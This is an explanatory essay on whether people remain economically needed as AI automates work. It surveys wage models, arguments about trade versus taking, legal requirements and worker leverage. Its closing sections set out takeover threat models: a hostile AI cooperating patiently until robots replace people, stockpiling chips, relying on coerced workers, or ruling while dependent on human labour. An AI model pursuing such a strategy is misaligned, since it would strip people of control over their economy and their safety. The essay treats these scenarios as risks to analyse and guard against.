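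The argument breaks down if the resources that keep a person alive could do more work by running an AI. In the inspection example, an hour of the person's work saves the AI 20 units of research, or a fiftieth of an hour of its time. But suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive could instead run a twentieth of an AI copy. That would do 5 inspections an hour to the person's 2, so whoever controls those resources would gain by replacing the person.

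The gap would actually be wider, because a person needs food and shelter for all 168 hours of the week but might work for only 40 of them. In a week, that twentieth of an AI would do 840 inspections, and the person would do 80.

The person still has a comparative advantage in inspections, but Ricardo's argument is about how to divide work between parties who both exist. It doesn't establish whether supporting one of them is the best use of the resources.

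One person's share of the world's energy use could plausibly run about a twentieth of an AI copy. World energy use averages about 2.4 kilowatts per person, and a Rubin chip draws about 1.8 kilowatts, so the fraction would be about a twentieth if a copy needed 27 chips. Companies usually run many copies on the same group of chips, so each copy may need far fewer.

Smith replies that the main limits on the supply of computing power are specific to making chips, rather than energy, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. The shortages of advanced packaging and memory fit this argument, although electricity is now scarce in some places too.

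Even if Smith is right about chips today, the protection he describes could be short-lived. Suppose a person does 2 inspections an hour, and the resources needed to support that person could instead run one four-hundredth of an AI copy, enough to do a quarter of an inspection an hour. The AI would have to become eight times as efficient to match the person. At the 2.5-fold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues found for pretraining, that would take a little over two years, or longer if the person also became more productive.

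When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had argued only that people could keep good jobs, not that they would. He now reads the essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Such laws would deliberately keep AI scarce, so the economic need for people would depend on them.

### Wages when computation can do all the work

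In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen if AI could do every job, given enough computing power, and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and delivering goods are bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts might be supplementary.

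In Restrepo's model, AI eventually works in all the bottleneck jobs, and people either work alongside it or do supplementary jobs. Ricardo's argument suggests a different division, in which AI does some of the bottleneck jobs and leaves the others to people. But the number of people is limited, so the jobs left to them would hold back everything else, and it would eventually be worth using computing power for those jobs as well.

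People would still earn wages, because their work saves computing power that has other uses. But no one could earn more than it would cost to replace them with computation. In the inspection example, an hour of human work could earn at most the value of a fiftieth of an AI hour. Supplementary jobs would pay less than their replacement cost, since otherwise someone would automate them.

Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of each unit of computing power falls as the supply grows, then levels off above zero, and wages level off with it. If AI also keeps improving technology, the model's equations imply that wages keep rising. Either way, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power.

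Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how soon computers could have more computing power than all human brains combined. Estimates for one human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. A 2023 estimate put the peak capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹. If that capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has, it would match that of the brains in about 8 to 13 years. This assumes that an AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, which may be badly wrong.

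A person can earn a wage without the economy needing them. Suppose 1,000 copies of the AI work alongside 50 paid human inspectors, who together add as much output as one more copy would. If the inspectors all left, output would fall by about 0.1%. Restrepo points out that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his model "we would not be missed".

Wages might be a poor guide to when this will happen. In *We Won't be Missed*, if computing power is plentiful and automation is held back by a lack of better algorithms, a group's pay can stay high until AI takes over its last remaining task, then drop immediately. In *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek similarly expects that wages across the whole economy will probably rise until automation passes some threshold, then collapse.

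Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages. If labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AI, because they could always set up an economy without AI and produce what they used to. But if land or energy is scarce too, that separate economy would have to compete with AI's owners for it. Restrepo thinks the damage to wages would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

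Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is less reassured. Barnett writes output as

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

L is labour, human or AI, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. If L and K both double on the same amount of land, the wage falls by a factor of 2^c. If c is 0.1, each doubling cuts the wage by about 7%, and ten doublings halve it.

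Better technology could more than make up for this for a long time, but probably not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive is roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within a century.

Barnett points out that this wouldn't necessarily mean starvation, because people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. Someone who owned enough farmland to live on could survive at any wage, provided nobody took the land.

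### Trading, taking and talking to ants

Ricardo's argument also assumes that the stronger party will trade rather than take what it wants. Yudkowsky attacks this assumption in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). He notes that the argument doesn't show that Europeans would get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land, because their labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land.

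Yudkowsky was responding to the claim that a superintelligence with the whole solar system to use would leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. That is the same fraction as $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to just anyone who wants it. Yudkowsky argues that wealth alone would likewise give a superintelligence no reason to spare Earth's sunlight, though it might do so if it cared about people.

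*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the failure to the assumption that each party can refuse to trade. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal can each make their own cloth and wine, so neither has to accept a deal that makes it worse off. If England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for each country to make what it was comparatively best at, but the English ruler could keep all the gains. Horses could never refuse. Their number in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, according to figures in the comments on the essay.

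Katja Grace (2023) disputes the common analogy that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we have no way to tell them what we want or what we would pay. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue into tiny cracks, and we can't force them to do it. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could sweep a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour.

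AI systems can talk to us, so the communication barrier that keeps us from trading with ants wouldn't apply. Grace concedes, however, that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Ants can do things we can't because they are tiny, but AI with good enough robots might do everything that people do. Her argument therefore gives more reason to expect trade while people still have skills that AI lacks than it does after that.

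Even then, she notes, people could offer to stay out of the way, and accepting might take an AI less effort than fighting them. A commenter in *Comparative advantage and AI* suspects that killing people or depriving them of resources would be quicker and easier. Which is easier depends on how well people could defend themselves, so it has little to do with how productive they are.

Communicating with people also takes time. The AI in the example needs only 36 seconds for an inspection. If explaining each inspection to a person and checking the result takes longer than that, hiring the person wastes the AI's time. A comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares such help to a toddler's offer to cook dinner.

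### When the law requires a person

Technologik describes an economy in which machines do nearly all the buying and selling. In its example, someone asks an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease. That AI pays a second to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the metals, and the third pays a fourth for a power plant. The AIs could pay one another trillions of dollars before any person buys anything. But the cure would still have to get past courts and regulators, and people would have to decide how much risk to accept.

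Technologik adds that the whole chain exists only because a person wanted a cure. That is true as long as AI systems follow instructions, as Technologik assumes, but a system that pursued its own goals wouldn't need a person to ask for anything.

Legal need differs from the other two kinds because people can create it deliberately. A government could require a person to authorise every new power plant or every new generation of AI, even after the technical reasons for doing so had gone. But a rule can keep a person in the process without giving them real control. An official who must review 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and will soon approve whatever the system recommends.

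Cotra doubts that regulation would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology was ready. Most of the industry isn't heavily regulated, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate. The long queues for grid connections support Technologik's more pessimistic view of anything that involves building, but Cotra's view is more plausible for work inside AI companies.

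### Some people or everyone

A system could need some people without needing most of them. Cotra guesses that the current AI supply chain needs tens of millions of workers. Forty million would be 0.5% of the world's population. Those workers also depend on farmers, doctors and teachers, so the total needed is higher, but it could still be far below eight billion.

In their debate, Cotra suggests that an AI civilisation with millions of robots could manage with perhaps a few thousand people. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because jobs such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors are scattered all over the world.

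Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Sugar planters in the Caribbean depended on enslaved workers, yet worked so many to death that they had to keep buying more. Most retired people, by contrast, produce nothing the economy needs, but many live comfortably because they have savings, pensions, votes and families who care about them.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* relies partly on this kind of protection. It argues that people differ from horses because they own the AIs and will spend the profits on things that other people make. Some people might well pay extra for a human musician or nurse. But these jobs would exist because people wanted human workers, and would disappear if people lost their property.

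### Whether dependence gives people leverage

People can threaten to stop working if an AI system can't run without them. The strength of that threat depends on how long each side could hold out. Britain's power stations needed coal in 1984, but the government had stockpiled large amounts before the miners went on strike, and the miners gave up after a year. An AI could likewise stockpile spare parts and chips. People might also come to rely on AI for food deliveries and hospitals, and then shutting it down would hurt them too.

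People's leverage also shrinks faster than the system's need for their labour. A system that needs 10 million workers has to find one willing person in every 800, while one that needs a thousand has to find only one in 8 million. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, volunteers or coerced workers could be enough to support an AI takeover.

AI could also make workers easier to replace while it still needed human labor. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligences might briefly use unskilled workers, coaching them through construction jobs by phone. Lee thinks that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, with people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he doubts that people would accept it. With such coaching, almost anyone could take a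 skilled engineer's place, so strikes by skilled engineers would be much less effective.

A hostile AI that depends on people has a strong reason not to kill everyone before it can maintain itself, but a much weaker reason not to take control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Kings ruled the peasants whose work they depended on. A patient system might also cooperate for years while people built the robots that would make them unnecessary, and nobody would see a reason to withhold their labor until it was too late.

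Workers might lose their leverage to the people who own the AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Governments and employers now have to take some account of what workers want because they need workers' labour and taxes. A small group that owned a fully automated economy could ignore them, even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked.

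A superintelligence's dependence on people could still give them time to set conditions, perhaps ten years on Cotra's forecast or fifty on Lee's. For example, governments could allow fully automated robot factories only after independent testers had confirmed that people could shut down the AI running them. But the first country to build an economy of such factories would gain enormous economic and military advantages, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, so every government would be tempted to drop the condition. An agreement would hold only if it included every country capable of building the factories, and governments would have to reach it while the factories still needed human builders.
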